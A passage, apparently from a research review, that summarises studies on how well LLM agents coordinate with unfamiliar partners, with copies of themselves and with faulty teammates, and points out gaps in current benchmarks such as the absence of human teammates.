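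But Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that leading language models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. They attribute this largely to weak reasoning about what the partner believes. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the agents in this study used simple, general-purpose setups, whereas Chirra's team let the models test and revise a program before meeting a new partner. A direct comparison would have the same models play the same game with both setups.

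A model's results can also depend on its place in the team. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), many models that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, and the success of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that a faulty member lowered performance by 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy and by up to 23.7% in teams with other structures.

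The effect of training is much less clear, because CooperBench and the benchmarks of Huang's and Wu's teams compare finished models that differ in size, data and developer. They can't show whether a particular change in training raises both success and robustness. Knott and colleagues could test this in Overcooked because they changed one part of the training at a time. None of the three benchmarks includes human teammates, so they also don't show whether the models that cope best with a faulty or difficult teammate would work best with people.
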